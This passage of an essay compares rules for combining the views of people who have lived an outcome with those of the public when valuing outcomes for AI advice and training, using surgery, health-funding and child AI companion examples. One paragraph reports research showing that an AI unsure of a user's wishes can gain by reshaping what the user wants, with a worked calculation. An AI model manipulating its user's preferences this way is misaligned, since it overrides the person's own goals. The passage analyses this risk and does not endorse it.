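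Some of the rise in harm ratings may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that pressure towards one answer should have increased agreement. The posts were also synthetic, and the researchers chose ones that people were likely to read differently depending on their backgrounds. Still, the study suggests that developers who consult insiders should also ask them to think about what they have lived through, or they may judge the answer much as anyone else would.

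### Four rules for combining reports

A developer has to choose a rule before choosing weights. Under *insiders first*, reports from people who have lived an outcome determine its value wherever such reports exist. Under *public first*, a representative sample of the public decides. A *weighted mixture* gives each group's reports some weight. Under a *split*, insiders tell everyone what the outcome is like, and the public decides how to trade it against other goods.

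| Rule | Advice to one user | A rule for everyone | An outcome no one has lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders first | Well informed, but may impose other people's changed priorities | Lets a small group decide how to spend shared money | Gives no answer |
| Public first | Relies on people who neither know the outcome nor live with it | Fair, but may rest on a false picture | Gives an answer based on guesses |
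| Weighted mixture | Hides a disagreement the user should know about | Workable if people accept the weights | Turns into public first |
| Split | Works if the user makes the trade instead of the public | Informed and fair, if the public listens | Leaves the public to decide under ignorance |

### Advice to one user

Putting insiders first would mean advising the man to decline the operation, and putting the public first would mean advising him to have it. With a mixture, the advice would depend on the analyst's assumptions. Under all three rules, he would not decide for himself how much four extra years matter.

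The split works well here if people who have lived the outcomes describe them and he, instead of the public, weighs the trade-off. In training, annotators who have lived either outcome would check whether the description was accurate, and nobody would score the answer on whether it recommended surgery.

He may still want to know what people like him chose. Gordon and colleagues suggest that doctors could use a jury that reflects a patient's preferences about quality of life. If the jurors were insiders who had shared his priorities when they faced the same decision, their reports would be less likely to reflect goals he doesn't have. Few datasets record what people cared about before an outcome, so a developer would have to collect that information.

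Giving weight to both kinds of report carries an extra risk when a system can influence the person it advises. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure of what someone wants can gain by making the person want something easier to satisfy. Suppose it gives 90% of the weight to a user's original wishes and 10% to the wishes he would have after it had influenced him. If it leaves him alone, the best outcome it can achieve scores 0.50. If it changes him, the outcome scores 1 by his new wishes and 0.45 by his old ones, for a total of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.505. Even a small weight on the new wishes can therefore give the system a reason to change him.

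### A rule for everyone

Suppose an AI system helps a health service decide whether to fund the ten-year cure for £100,000, and the service pays up to £25,000 per QALY. The cure meets that limit only if the condition's value is 0.60 or less, so the public-first rule funds it and the insiders-first rule rejects it. With a mixture, the value depends on one analyst's guess about how far the patients have adapted. The cure costs about £22,000 per QALY if the value is 0.55 and about £28,000 if it is 0.64, so the patients could lose the cure because of that guess.

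Setting the weights by formula still involves guesswork. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes combining the priorities of seven groups, including regulators, technical experts, industry and affected communities. Each group is scored partly on its expertise and partly on how much the system affects it, and a formula converts the scores into shares of the total weight. If all seven scores are equal, each group gets 14%. If affected communities score one point more than the rest, they get 31%. But someone has to decide how many points being affected is worth. Giving every group an equal vote is also a subjective decision by the people running the project, as *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) observes.

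The case for the split is strongest here, because the money is shared. An American expert panel recommended something close to this split in 1996, calling for values from a representative sample of fully informed members of the community. A citizens' jury, a small group who hear evidence and discuss it before making a recommendation, could provide such values. Writing in 2017, Brazier and colleagues knew of no citizens' jury that had valued health states.

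In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) apply a version of this split to AI, separating what the public wants from predictions about how to achieve it. If Alice compares two replies to someone in a health crisis, she may want the person to survive but choose the wrong reply because she knows little about medicine. The researchers therefore had about 600 Americans help set objectives for how a chatbot should handle mental health questions. Seven mental health experts then wrote rules for meeting those objectives.

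Public support for the final sets of objectives was at least 96%. A language model then scored 65 chatbot replies against the experts' rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' judgments of whether the replies served the objectives. The method can therefore turn objectives the public supports and rules written by experts into a score for training.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the process dropped any objective with 75% support or less. People also agree more easily on aims than on what to sacrifice for them. The researchers scored the rules by weighting every objective equally, which settled the trade-offs that the split is supposed to leave to the public.

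The experts in this study were professionals, and the process did not require them to have lived with mental illness. To use the split for lived outcomes, a developer would have to give some of the experts' work to insiders, who would also need some protection from being outvoted. Konya and colleagues required each objective to have more than 66% support in every group they examined. They grouped people by characteristics such as age, religion, education and political party, but not by experience of mental illness, so an objective could pass even if most people with a serious mental illness rejected it.

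### An outcome no one has lived

Finally, suppose a developer is deciding whether to offer children an AI companion designed to stay with them into adulthood. Nobody has lived this outcome yet, so insiders first can't produce a value, and a mixture becomes public first. Public first produces a value, but nobody has measured how badly people forecast this outcome. If the public's value is 0.50 and the uncertainty is 0.30, the true value could easily be 0.20 or 0.80.

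The split at least makes the missing evidence obvious. The public can still decide some things without a forecast, such as how much risk to accept on children's behalf and whether to begin with a small trial that families can leave. It can also set objectives in advance, for example that children should be able to make friends and cope with people who disagree with them. Researchers could then check whether these objectives were met as the children grew up, rather than relying only on whether the children were content.

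People with partly similar experiences, such as adults who have used an AI companion for several years, could give evidence in the meantime. Their reports would deserve a wide margin of error, because an adult who starts using a companion already knows what life is like without one. Once the first children had grown up, they could report on the outcome itself. They might think some of the public's objectives were mistaken, and the developer would then have to decide whether they had learned something or adapted to a loss.
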